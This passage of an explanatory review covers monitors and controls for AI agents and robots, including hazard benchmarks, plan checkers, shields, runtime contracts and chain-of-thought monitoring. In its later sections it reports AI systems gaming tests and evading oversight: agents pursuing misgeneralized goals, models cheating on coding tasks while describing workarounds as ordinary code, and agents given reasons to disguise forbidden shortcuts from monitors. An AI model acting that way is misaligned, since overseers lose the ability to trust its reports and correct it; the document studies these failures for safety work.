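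*GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes likelihood into account. It rates the severity and likelihood of harm from 1 to 5 each, multiplies the two, and counts a result of 9 or more as unsafe. In one example, a living room contains a scented candle, a lighter, a coffee table and curtains. Lighting the candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill could set fire to the curtains. The benchmark contains 1,512 pairs of instructions, one safe and one unsafe, and each pair shares a picture.

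Three judges who saw only the text rated both kinds of instruction as overwhelmingly benign, so a monitor that reads only words would miss most of these hazards unless it flagged every mention of things like candles. Thirteen vision-language models that also saw the picture still caught an average of only 30.1% of the unsafe instructions, and accepted 88.1% of the safe ones. They got both halves of a pair right only 24.1% of the time.

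Multiplying severity by likelihood also has a drawback for this purpose. An outcome with the highest severity and the lowest likelihood scores only 5, so Lu and colleagues leave such cases out of the benchmark. A criticality model should probably flag some of them, since asking a question is a small burden compared with a rare catastrophe.

Potential harm is therefore easier to judge mainly when many false alarms are acceptable. A monitor that must raise few false alarms needs visual information about the scene, and both 2026 monitors take a camera image as input.

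### EMBGuard: one subtask and one image

*EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMBGuard, a monitor that receives a picture of the scene and a subtask in words. It outputs whether the subtask is risky and, if so, the type of risk and a description of the hazard. The seven types are fire, electrical hazards, slips and falls, cuts, crushing, contamination or infection, and exposure to chemicals. Choi and colleagues based them on an international classification of injuries and a US database of hospital injury reports. They left collisions to the robot's motion planning, so the monitor isn't meant to detect that an arm will knock over a glass while picking up a plate.

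They trained two versions, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, on 15,100 pairs of a generated image and an action. The pairs come from about 2,400 scenarios, which they varied systematically. In one scenario, a plant stands above a power strip and the action is to water the plant. One variant adds another hazard, such as an unstable table. In another, the robot moves the power strip instead of watering the plant, and in a third there is no power strip. The last two variants are safe, and the model learns from them that neither a visible hazard nor a particular action is enough to make a subtask risky.

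The results on real photographs were poor. Choi and colleagues took 329 pictures in homes and laboratories, 179 of them paired with a risky action. The 4-billion-parameter version of EMBGuard judged 54.3% of the cases correctly, no better than the 54.4% a monitor would have scored by flagging every case. The smaller version scored 51.6%. The best general-purpose model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 58.4%, and people averaged 85.6% on a sample of 40 pictures. The larger EMBGuard did better on 563 held-out examples with generated images, where it scored 71.2% and flagging everything would have scored 63.8%.

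False alarms were the main problem for Gemini-2.5-Pro, which classified 83.3% of the safe cases as risky. In GuardianBench, by contrast, models missed most of the hazards. The two studies used different models and prompts, but the difference may also come from the pictures. Half of EMBGuard's safe test cases show a real hazard that the action avoids, whereas GuardianBench's scenes look harmless. Models that rely mainly on how dangerous a scene looks would therefore raise false alarms in EMBGuard and miss hazards in GuardianBench. GuardianBench provides some evidence for this, because most models gave the same verdict on both instructions in a pair.

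Choi and colleagues also ran EMBGuard on simulated household tasks in which exactly one step was risky. The larger version accepted 61.5% of the safe steps, compared with 42.8% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 71.0% for GPT-5.1. If its errors were independent, a safe five-step plan would pass without a false alarm only about 9% of the time (0.615⁵). *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested EMBGuard in another simulator, where it wrongly stopped 19.4% of safe instructions when it checked the agent's plan with an image, and 31.1% when it had only the text.

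Hazard descriptions matter because the agent can use them to find a safer way to continue. At risky steps, agents chose a suitable remedy 90.4% of the time when given the correct risk type and hazard, and 28.4% of the time when both were wrong. On the real photographs, the larger EMBGuard correctly identified the hazard in only 14.6% of the risky cases it had caught, so an agent relying on its explanations would often try to fix the wrong problem.

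Speed is less of an obstacle. A check took 0.5 to 0.7 seconds on one graphics card. That would be far too slow for Director's goals, but a subgoal for a household robot like π0.5 can last half a minute. A harder problem is that the monitor relies only on what the camera shows. Choi and colleagues give the example of a lit stove outside the field of view.

### PlanGuard: the whole plan at once

Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue in *PlanGuard* that checking subtasks one by one misses dangers that arise from their combination. Their monitor receives the picture, the user's instruction and the complete plan before the robot acts. It returns "safe" or "unsafe", with a reason on request. Like EMBGuard, it checks for physical danger and does not judge whether the plan serves the user's objective.

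To make the data, Chen and colleagues combined 28 kinds of scene with 12 types of hazard and generated tasks in pairs. The tasks in each pair differ only in the instruction or in one detail of the scene, and that difference introduces the hazard. They generated a picture for each task and inspected each one by hand. Six planning models then wrote plans for the tasks. The researchers trained the monitor on plans from five of the models and used the sixth to test it on an unfamiliar planner.

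Three AI models labelled each of the 13,692 training plans as safe or unsafe, and the majority label was used. The models assessed each step, how the steps affect one another, and dangers that might appear only later. They also received a hint about the relevant safety precaution. By majority vote, 5,632 plans were safe and 8,060 unsafe. Three human experts relabelled a random 1% without seeing the models' labels, and the majority vote agreed with them 96% of the time.

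Experts reviewed every label in the 1,992-plan test set and removed cases that were wrong or that they could not resolve. This makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes some of the hardest plans. Half the plans are safe and half are unsafe. One part of the set resembles the training data, and the other three contain new kinds of scene, new hazards or plans from the new planner.

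Chen and colleagues report accuracy and a second measure called F1. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged plans that are really unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe plans that the monitor flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. It does not count the safe plans a monitor correctly accepts, so a monitor that flags everything can still score fairly well. On a test set that is half unsafe, such a monitor has 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 66.7.

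PlanGuard-2B, the version of PlanGuard with 2 billion parameters, had an average accuracy of 87.15% and an F1 of 87.21. The table compares it with some of the other systems. The last two columns are approximate values calculated from the published accuracy and F1, together with the numbers of safe and unsafe plans.

| Monitor | Accuracy (%) | F1 | Unsafe plans caught | Safe plans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
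| PlanGuard-2B | 87.15 | 87.21 | 87% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 81.43 | 81.48 | 82% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.77 | 77.10 | 68% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.53 | 80.70 | 86% | 27% |
| EMBGuard-2B, step by step | 60.92 | 68.96 | 87% | 65% |
| Llama Guard 4 (content filter) | 57.02 | 29.55 | 19% | 5% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.5 misses about a third of the unsafe plans, while Claude Opus 4.6 flags about a quarter of the safe ones. Content filters, which look for harmful text or images, accept most of the dangerous plans because the wording is not offensive or openly harmful. The best of the three filters that Chen and colleagues tested reached 64.01%.

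PlanGuard's advantage over much larger models comes mostly from the labelled plans. Training on them raised the accuracy of a smaller, 0.8-billion-parameter version from 57.5% to 79.4%. Further training with a 27-billion-parameter model as the teacher raised it to 82.2%. PlanGuard-2B was also fairly robust, with 84.8% accuracy on types of hazard absent from its training.

A false alarm rate of 13% could still be a nuisance in a home, where nearly all plans are safe. If 10 plans in 1,000 were dangerous, PlanGuard-2B would catch about 9 of them and raise about 130 false alarms, so only about one alarm in sixteen would be genuine. The false alarm rate in homes might be lower than 13%, because many of the safe test plans come from tasks that closely resemble dangerous ones. But applying Spielberg and Azaria's 95% threshold would raise it, since PlanGuard-2B catches only about 87% of the unsafe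 plans.

### Safe steps in a dangerous order

Chen and colleagues illustrate the case for checking whole plans with a stove and some napkins. The robot's plan is to:

1. turn on the burner;
2. put the napkins beside the stove.

The initial picture shows the burner off and no napkins nearby. If a monitor checks both steps against this picture, the first appears safe because nothing nearby could catch fire, and the second appears safe because it puts the napkins next to a cold stove. The monitor therefore passes both steps, even though carrying them out may ignite the napkins.

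The monitor's mistake is to check both steps, a₁ and a₂, in the initial scene, s₀. The danger is in doing a₂ in s₁, the scene after a₁, where the burner is on. To find this danger, the monitor has to work out how each step changes the scene for the next.

To test this ability, Chen and colleagues built a separate set of 100 plans, with a safe plan and an unsafe plan for each of 50 ordinary tasks. Both plans for a task share the same instruction and picture. Each step of an unsafe plan looks safe by itself, but the sequence is dangerous. An AI model wrote the tasks and plans, and experts kept the ones that were valid and difficult. Each monitor judged the plans in two ways. In the step-by-step test, it checked every subtask against the initial picture and flagged the plan if it flagged any subtask. In the whole-plan test, it read the complete plan once.

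The plan counts in the table below again follow from the published accuracy and F1. The last row shows what flagging every plan would achieve.

| Monitor | Method | Unsafe plans caught (of 50) | Safe plans flagged (of 50) | Accuracy (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBGuard-2B | step by step | 32 | 33 | 49 | 55.65 |
| EMBGuard-2B | whole plan | 27 | 22 | 55 | 54.55 |
| PlanGuard-0.8B | step by step | 31 | 23 | 58 | 59.62 |
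| PlanGuard-0.8B | whole plan | 39 | 29 | 60 | 66.10 |
| PlanGuard-2B | step by step | 30 | 24 | 56 | 57.69 |
| PlanGuard-2B | whole plan | 44 | 27 | 67 | 72.73 |
| Flag every plan | | 50 | 50 | 50 | 66.67 |

Reading the whole plan helped PlanGuard-2B catch 14 more unsafe plans than checking step by step, while wrongly flagging only 3 more safe ones. With the whole plan, its precision was 62% (44 of 71) and its recall was 88% (44 of 50), which gives the F1 of 72.73. The step-by-step method caught 30 unsafe plans, even though their steps look safe one at a time. But it also flagged 24 safe plans, so most of those catches probably came from a general tendency to flag plans.

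However, 67% is not a good accuracy when guessing gives 50%, and with only 100 plans the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. F1 makes the result look a little better than it is, because a monitor that flags every plan scores 66.67. The smaller PlanGuard scored just below that even when given the whole plan.

PlanGuard-2B caught about the same share of unsafe plans here as on the main test (88% compared with 87%), but it flagged 54% of the safe plans, up from 13%. One explanation is that it reacts to the elements of a hazard, such as a burner and napkins in the same plan, without reliably detecting whether they come together at a dangerous moment. If so, this is a more sophisticated version of the mistake about detergent in the laundry. Spielberg and Azaria would tolerate such a mistake, but an owner who is asked about roughly half the safe plans of this type might not.

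### Checking each step as it comes

The comparison is somewhat unfair to step-by-step checking, because the monitor had only the initial picture. In deployment, it could take a new picture before every step. By the time the robot picked up the napkins, the picture would show a lit burner, and the monitor could flag the danger even without seeing the rest of the plan. A runtime contract, a rule enforced while the plan runs, could also catch the problem by requiring the burner to be off before anything flammable comes near.

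New pictures help a monitor only if the danger is visible. In the simulated tasks that Choi and colleagues prepared, a running microwave looked much the same as one that was off, so they edited the picture to add a glow. An electric hob can be hot without glowing, and a real monitor's pictures would not be edited to show the heat. The plan, or a record of the earlier steps, would still show that the robot had turned the hob on.

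Memory is also the only option when there is no plan to read. Spielberg and Azaria's agent chooses each subgoal after finishing the last one, so a monitor can't check the whole sequence in advance, but it can check each new subgoal together with everything the agent has already done. *SciTrace* (2026) describes a check of this kind for software agents that do scientific research. The check detected 78.8% of test tasks in which an existing monitor had approved every tool call but a language model judged the full sequence unsafe. In one case, the agent searched a database of pathogen genomes, looked up the regions linked to antibiotic resistance, and then asked for a protein structure prediction. The existing monitor approved all three requests. The sequence check blocked the third and redirected the agent to a harmless organism.

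## The case for limiting actions

People who favour limiting actions point out that a monitor that reads only subgoals cannot tell whether a robot picking up a plate will knock over the glass beside it. A subgoal harms nobody until the agent acts on it, so they want the last check to come just before an action is carried out, when it can stop a harmful action whatever the goal behind it. This check does not require decoding latent goals or predicting how the worker will carry out a subgoal. It also works on agents that have no subgoals to read.

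In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) also argue that a learned policy may be too complicated for anyone to verify, but the rule it must not break can be short, such as "the tank must never overflow". A fairly simple program, which they call a shield, can enforce a short rule. The shield does not depend on how the agent works inside, so engineers can attach it to a finished agent. *Follow the STARs* (2025) adds that engineers who build a rule into the training have to retrain the agent when the rule changes, whereas a shield avoids this because it treats the agent as a black box.

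### How a shield works

Most of the work happens before the agent runs:

1. Engineers write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next". The rule has to say that something bad never happens, so that any violation shows up after a finite number of steps.
2. They build an abstract model of the environment with a limited number of states. It can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule, but it must include everything relevant that the real environment might do.
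3. A program computes W, the set of states from which the agent can keep to the rule forever, whatever the environment does. It treats the problem as a game in which the environment chooses what happens and the agent chooses how to respond.
4. While the agent runs, the shield checks each proposed action. If the action leads to a state in W, it goes ahead. If not, the shield substitutes one that does.

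Suppose a robot moves one square at a time (up, down, left or right) on this grid:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | floor | floor | wet floor | stairwell |
| **B** | floor | floor | floor | floor |

The rule is that the robot must never enter the stairwell. In the model, the robot moves as intended on ordinary floor, but on the wet floor it may slide one square to the right whatever it tries to do.

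To find W, the program starts with the seven squares that do not break the rule. It then removes any square where the robot has no move that is certain to keep it inside the set. It removes A3, because a robot there may slide into the stairwell. Losing one square can make others unsafe, so the program checks again. Each of the remaining six squares has at least one move that is certain to end within the six, so the calculation stops and these squares form W.

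The shield blocks only three moves: right from A2, up from B3 and up from B4. Moving from A2 to A3 breaks no rule by itself, but the shield blocks it because one step later it may be too late to prevent a violation. A check on immediate results would miss this. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. The shield still lets the robot walk along the bottom row, right beside the danger. The researchers call this minimum interference, and they prove that their shield forbids an action only if, under the model, the action could lead to a violation that no later choice is sure to prevent.

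The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe. Replacement suits deployed agents because the agent doesn't have to take the shield into account. The agent can also rank the actions, and the shield then picks the highest-ranked safe one.

A rule can cover a sequence of actions as well as a single one. In one test, a robot on a 9-by-9 grid was allowed to cross a bomb but not to stay on it for more than two steps in a row, so the shield had to track the number of consecutive steps. In another example, the water in a tank must stay below 100 litres. Once the valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds, letting in up to 2 litres per second. This could add 6 litres before the valve can close, so the shield prevents it from opening when the level is above 93 litres.

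The shields for the grids, the tank and a simulated car each took two seconds or less to compute. Alshiekh and colleagues report that the shielded agents did at least as well at their tasks as the unshielded ones and usually learned faster.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee is a proof about the abstract model. It applies to the real environment only if the rule covers what people want to prevent, the model includes everything the environment can do, and the sensor readings are correct. If somebody spills water on A2 after the engineers build the model, the shield will still let the robot go there, and it may slide to A3 and then into the stairwell.

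The proof offers no protection once the model turns out to be wrong. If the environment does something the model rules out, the game counts as won from then on, so a shield built exactly this way would allow every later action. A cautious engineer would probably make the robot stop instead.

The shield also has to stay on after training. In one of the training methods, when the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the agent receives the reward for the safe action. It therefore never learns to avoid the unsafe action, and may keep proposing it for as long as it runs.

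Engineers don't need a model if they can recognize each dangerous action immediately. In *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues wrote five rules by hand for an agent in a grid with water, a door and a light switch. One rule forbids the agent from stepping forward when it faces water. Another requires the light to be on before the agent enters a room, because its sensors cannot detect water in the dark. The agent never died in 150 randomly generated grids, whereas without the rules it died thousands of times per training run on average. But Mallozzi and colleagues assumed perfect perception and correctly written rules, and they tested the system only during training.

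### Predicting violations from past runs

An alternative to writing rules for each dangerous action is to learn the warning signs. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, trained a monitor on past runs that they had labelled as safe or unsafe. It reads the agent's Q-values, which are its estimates of the total future reward from taking each available action. The monitor groups two states together if the Q-values of every action a fall into the same bucket:

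⌈Q(s₁, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a) / d⌉

Here d is the width of the bucket and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With d = 0.2, a state whose two actions have Q-values of 0.51 and 0.33 gets the values 3 and 2. A state with Q-values of 0.58 and 0.39 gets the same values, so the monitor treats the two states as one. In a highway-driving simulation, this reduced 115,730 states to 136 groups.

At each step, the monitor records which groups the agent has visited so far in the run. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, turns this record into a probability that the run will end in a violation. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that probability reaches 50%. Each test consisted of 1,000 runs:

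| Task | Violations caught | False alarm rate | Average steps left at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 99 of 99 | 1% | 104 |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 132 of 132 | 0.2% | 74 |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 4.8% | 3 |

On the highway task, the most realistic of the three, the monitor missed about a third of the crashes and raised 46 false alarms, more than the number of crashes it caught. Every violation in these tests reduced the agent's reward, so its Q-values could reflect the danger, but they might not reflect a harm that has no effect on the reward.

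SMARLA predicts violations but needs a separate mechanism to block them. It also requires an agent that chooses from a fixed list of actions, which excludes most robots that set continuous joint torques. It is best understood as an early demonstration that a monitor can sometimes give warning without a hand-built model.

### Contracts for household robots

More recent systems use language models to prepare the rules, and ordinary programs to enforce them. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which checks a command before the robot makes a plan, then checks the robot's actions.

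In the first stage, a language model looks for hazards in the command, the surroundings and what it can tell about the person the robot is serving. It also lists important facts that are missing. The system tries to match each hazard to a template in a library written by people, and a fixed set of rules makes the decision. SafeGate rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented. It defers to the user if a crucial fact is missing or the library has no template for a hazard. Otherwise, it authorizes the command and compiles the matching templates into a contract with three parts:

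- guards, which must hold before a particular action;
- invariants, which must hold throughout the task;
- abort conditions, which stop the robot immediately.

If a robot's task is to bring someone hot coffee, a guard might require a lid on the cup before the robot lifts it. An invariant might require the cup to stay upright, and an abort condition might be a child coming within half a metre.

SafeGate first steps through the plan symbolically to see whether it would break the contract. During the task, it checks guards and abort conditions before each action, and invariants and abort conditions afterwards. After any violation, the monitor halts the robot and rejects every further action, so the planner cannot override the halt. But when an invariant fails after an action, the cup may already have tipped over, so preventing the first spill depends on the guards and the initial plan check.

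On a benchmark of 230 commands, SafeGate accepted none of the 100 unsafe ones and 92.8% of the safe ones. GPT-4o, asked to judge the commands directly, also accepted no unsafe ones but only 51.8% of the safe ones. Two earlier rule-based systems accepted 26% and 39% of the unsafe commands. SafeGate did less well on ambiguous commands, where the correct response was to ask for more information. It asked in only 28.3% of these cases, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o.

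These results are encouraging, although no failures in 100 cases is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. They are also weak evidence for limiting actions, because the benchmark tested only the decision on the command. Obi and colleagues ran 30 more scenarios in simulation, all of them hazardous. SafeGate blocked every one, but so would a system that blocked everything. For the contracts, the researchers report only qualitative results from a real robot, and they did not measure how often the permanent halt prevents harm or stops a robot needlessly.

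### Turning laboratory rules into checks

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence about checks on individual actions. Its system starts from the safety manuals and chemical warnings that laboratories already have. A fine-tuned language model translates each written rule into a structured record of the hazard type, substances, condition to check, relevant actions, severity and response. For example, the rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach, applies to pouring, transferring and mixing, and the response is to block the action.

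A compiler turns the record into a small program, so no language model has to run while the robot is moving. Before each action, the relevant programs check the contents, volume and temperature of the containers. The system then allows, modifies or blocks the action.

The main result is that unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8% when the monitors' language model was fine-tuned. Both figures were measured with a monitor in place, so the comparison shows the benefit of better translation. It does not show how much harm would occur without a monitor.

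A test on 100 scripted scenarios, 70 of them unsafe, is more informative. LabGuard caught 41 of the unsafe scenarios. When human annotators did the translation, the same programs caught 54, so 13 of the misses came from translation errors. The other 16 involved hazards that none of the available programs could check, such as the heat released by a chemical reaction. LabGuard also flagged 7 of the 30 safe scenarios.

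In live simulation, LabGuard changed fewer than 0.5% of the robot's control steps, and average success did not fall on any task. However, the system itself logged the violations in these runs, so any hazards it missed would not appear in the log.

Yang and colleagues also tested a pouring task with a deliberately weak controller and scored each run by replaying it through the checks. Violations fell from 2.8 per run without LabGuard to 0.6 with it. Limits on speed and joint position alone reduced them to 0.9. Much of the benefit therefore came from limits that require no knowledge of chemistry. All of these experiments took place in simulation, without the sensor errors of a real laboratory.

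### Certifying controllers and bounding the whole

Checking goals and limiting actions can also work together. Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, show how to combine guarantees about separate low-level controllers into a guarantee about a whole task. Each controller is an option with:

- entry conditions, the states in which it may start;
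- exit conditions, the states it is meant to reach;
- a time limit;
- a required minimum probability of reaching an exit condition in time, from any entry condition.

A high-level model represents each controller as a single step that succeeds with its required probability and otherwise fails. The main theorem is that if every controller meets its requirement, the real system completes the task with at least the probability calculated from the model. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment.

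The main example is a labyrinth with lava in some rooms, where the agent must reach the goal safely with a probability of at least 95%. The planner first chose the short route past the lava, which required one controller to succeed 97% of the time. That controller reached only 88% after using up its training budget, so the planner switched to a longer route without lava. Evidence about low-level behaviour thus changed the subgoals that the upper level selected.

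To use the same approach for safety, engineers would certify a maximum probability of harm for each controller. A goal monitor would approve a subgoal only if the subgoal had a certified controller and the agent met one of that controller's entry conditions. The certificate would cover what happens on the way to the subgoal, including any actions that depart from it.

The bound for a whole run follows from simple addition. Suppose a run has 375 subgoals, as in one minute of Director's ant maze, and each has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm. Then:

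P(any harm) ≤ 375 × 0.0001 = 0.0375, or 3.75%

The harms do not have to be independent, but the limit for each subgoal must hold whatever happened earlier in the run. Multiplying the chances of avoiding harm then gives almost the same answer, 1 − 0.9999³⁷⁵ ≈ 3.7%.

A risk of 3.75% a minute is far too high for a robot that works near people. Over an hour, the robot would pursue 22,500 subgoals, and the sum of their risks would exceed 100%, so it would not limit the overall risk. To keep the risk for the hour below 1%, each subgoal would need a risk below about 1 in 2.25 million. If subgoals lasted longer, each could carry a higher risk. A household robot that sets one every 36 seconds pursues 100 an hour, so a 1 in 10,000 risk for each would keep the total to 1%. But there would be more time for something to go wrong during each one, so that limit would be harder to meet.

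Establishing such small risks would also take a lot of testing. Showing with 95% confidence that a controller causes harm less than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without any harm. Neary and colleagues used 300 runs for each estimate, which was enough to choose a route through the labyrinth. But 300 harmless runs could rule out only risks above about 1%, and 375 subgoals at 1% each give no useful bound. The runs also started from randomly chosen entry conditions, whereas the theorem requires a limit that holds for the worst one. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are rough.

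The method also does not fit Director well. It assumes that each controller reaches an exit condition before the next begins, but Director replaces its goal every eight steps whether or not the worker has reached it. A robot with a fixed library of skills would fit better.

A shield could reduce the amount of testing needed. If a shield covers the relevant harm, its proof shows that the harm cannot occur within the model, so the remaining risk comes from errors in the model, the sensors or the rule. The goal monitor could then be used mainly to track which goal the agent is pursuing. Gorbov and colleagues' results with checks on both actions and goals support this approach.

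### Unwritten rules, poor models and harmless steps

The most obvious drawback of limiting actions is that somebody has to write the rules beforehand. Obi and colleagues describe constraint-based checking as "structurally blind" to anything the engineer did not think of. SafeGate addresses this by prompting the user to create a new template when it finds a hazard that the library does not cover. This is sensible in principle, but it makes a householder responsible for writing a safety rule, and it works only if the language model detects the hazard.

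Even a good rule depends on an accurate model of the environment, and models of homes and other open environments are poor. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, that a camera image can show an object's shape but leave its weight, its friction and the contact between surfaces uncertain. The scene may also change while the robot is still computing its response. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their approach, but argue that this need is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the situation.

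Engineers can allow for uncertainty by making the model more cautious, but this restricts what the agent can do. Suppose any square in the grid might be wet. A robot anywhere in the top row could slide towards the stairwell one square at a time, so the program would remove the whole row from W. The safe set would shrink from six squares to four, and the robot could no longer do any job in the top row. In a real kitchen, where almost any object might slip, a fully cautious shield could prevent the robot from doing much at all.

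Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. Obi and colleagues include cases in which a robot completes an action safely but leaves a hazard behind, such as an object that somebody later trips over. A shield can handle some sequences, as the rules about the bomb and the valve show, but only if its designers anticipated them. Checking requests one by one failed to detect the danger in the *SciTrace* pathogen case, but a monitor like PlanGuard at least receives all the steps together.

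Rules that block harmful sequences of actions can be very hard to write for software agents. An office agent might open a customer list, save a copy and email a file to an outside address. Employees do all three every day, so banning any one of them would disrupt normal work. A rule against the combination would have to track the data through every change of format and filename, perhaps over several days. But if the agent's plan contained the subgoal "send the customer list to a competitor", a goal monitor could flag it before the agent opened the file.

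## The case for checking stated goals against behaviour and internal activity

A goal monitor can catch that plan only if the plan's stated subgoals reveal its purpose. If the subgoal read "back up the customer list", the monitor would probably approve it, and the file could still end up with the competitor. People who hold the third view therefore check stated goals against the agent's behaviour and the activity inside its network, and treat a mismatch as a warning sign.

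An agent's stated goal can be wrong even if the agent isn't deceptive. A decoder can misrepresent a latent goal, training can produce a goal that the designers did not intend, and a language model's written reasoning can leave out whatever led to its decision.

### Pictures that play no part in training the worker

Director's training never compares the decoded picture of a goal with the features of that goal that the worker responds to. The two tend to agree because both depend on the same 1,024 numbers, but the worker can learn to ignore some of what the picture shows, as it did with the wall textures in the balloon task.

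Suppose a robot trains in a building where the only red door is at the north end. The manager sets a goal, and the decoder turns it into a picture of a red door. The worker could earn its reward by recognizing the door or by heading north. If it learned to head north, then in a new building with the red door at the south end, the robot would walk away from the door while the picture still showed a red door. A monitor relying on the picture would predict the wrong behaviour.

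### The agent that ran past the coin

Simpler agents have failed in this way. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that keep their skills in a new environment but use them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. This failure, called goal misgeneralization, can be more dangerous than incompetence, because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can reach very bad outcomes that an incompetent one would not.

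Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Moving right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, so the training results could not have shown which goal the agent had learned.

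In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key made sense. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests. A monitor that read only the agent's subgoals would have judged "collect a key" reasonable every time. Only the surplus keys would have shown that the agent had come to treat keys as valuable in themselves.

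An agent's success can also be misleading about its goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right still got it in 59.1% of levels where the coin could be elsewhere. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, and the small difference could come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. An observer needs to know how often the agent would reach the coin by accident before counting a success as evidence that the coin is its goal.

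The simple remedy in these games was to vary the coin's position during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying its position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But the researchers knew which feature to vary because they had created the problem. A household robot's designers may not know which accidental patterns its training contains. These small game-playing agents are also only weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in today's systems.

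### Why a chain of thought can reveal a goal

The CoinRun agent could not describe its goal, but a language-model agent often writes its reasoning in plain language before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this text can be informative. The model may need to write down its reasoning for hard tasks, and may do so out of habit for easier ones.

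Most language models pass information through a fixed number of layers each time they produce a piece of text. The results can return to the earlier layers only through the text the model has written, so a long enough sequence of steps, each depending on the one before, has to go through the chain of thought. The model uses the chain of thought like a notepad for a multiplication too long to do in one's head.

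The usual training method also puts little pressure on the model to make its reasoning look innocent, because it rewards a good final answer and does not grade the reasoning directly. Korbak and colleagues report that misbehaving models often state their intentions openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone.

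Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor a model's written reasoning fragile, because several changes in how companies build models could remove it. More reinforcement learning could make this reasoning drift away from readable English, since only the result earns a reward. New architectures could let models reason at length without writing it down. Training models to give final answers that look good could also change the written reasoning, because the same network produces both.

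Grading the reasoning directly is another risk. Korbak and colleagues, citing a March 2025 paper by Baker and others, warn that this can make the text a less faithful account of how the model reaches its decisions. Suppose training penalizes any chain of thought that mentions cheating. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not mentioning it, and the penalty alone favours neither, so the suspicious phrases could disappear while the cheating continued. Because grading might also teach models to reason more safely, Korbak and colleagues want developers to weigh that benefit against the loss of information.

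Hudson (2025), in *Defining Monitorable and Useful Goals*, points out that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid alarms, because an alarm may stop it from achieving the goal. Hudson proposes a reward that removes this reason. The agent can override the monitor without penalty, and each action earns the value it would have had with the monitor overridden, plus a small bonus if the agent leaves the monitor on.

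For example, a forbidden shortcut might be worth 10 points to the agent if nobody intervenes, 4 if the monitor stops it, and 9 if the agent spends effort disguising it. Under an ordinary reward, the agent does better by disguising the shortcut, which earns it 9 points instead of 4. Under Hudson's reward with a bonus of 0.1, the open shortcut earns 10.1 and the disguised one 9.1. The agent still takes the shortcut, but it has no reason to hide it, so the monitor can catch it. This is a theoretical argument without experiments, and Hudson points out that the agent's reasoning could still be inaccurate for other reasons.

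### Less to read in GPT-6 Astra

The concern became more pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a monitor can learn substantially less from the model's chain of thought than from those of earlier models.

In the main tests, Astra performed a task and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer or whether it had tried to cheat on a coding task. The monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything. The score combines how often the monitor detects the behaviour when it is present with how often it correctly rules it out when it is absent, so a monitor cannot do well by flagging everything.

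The monitor did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning when it could read only the chain of thought. This was mainly because Astra wrote less. Its chains of thought were often short or nearly empty and left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more.

In a few tests, though, longer reasoning did not solve the problem. In one set of health questions, the researchers shifted Astra's answers by changing the prompt, but the reason given in its chain of thought appeared unrelated to the change. By contrast, in some coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, the monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol when both models wrote little, but the gap largely closed when both wrote more. The gap arose partly because Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code organization, while Sol more openly described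 getting around the rule. OpenAI does not regard Astra's wording as proof of deliberate concealment, but such euphemisms are equally unhelpful to a goal monitor whether or not they are deliberate.

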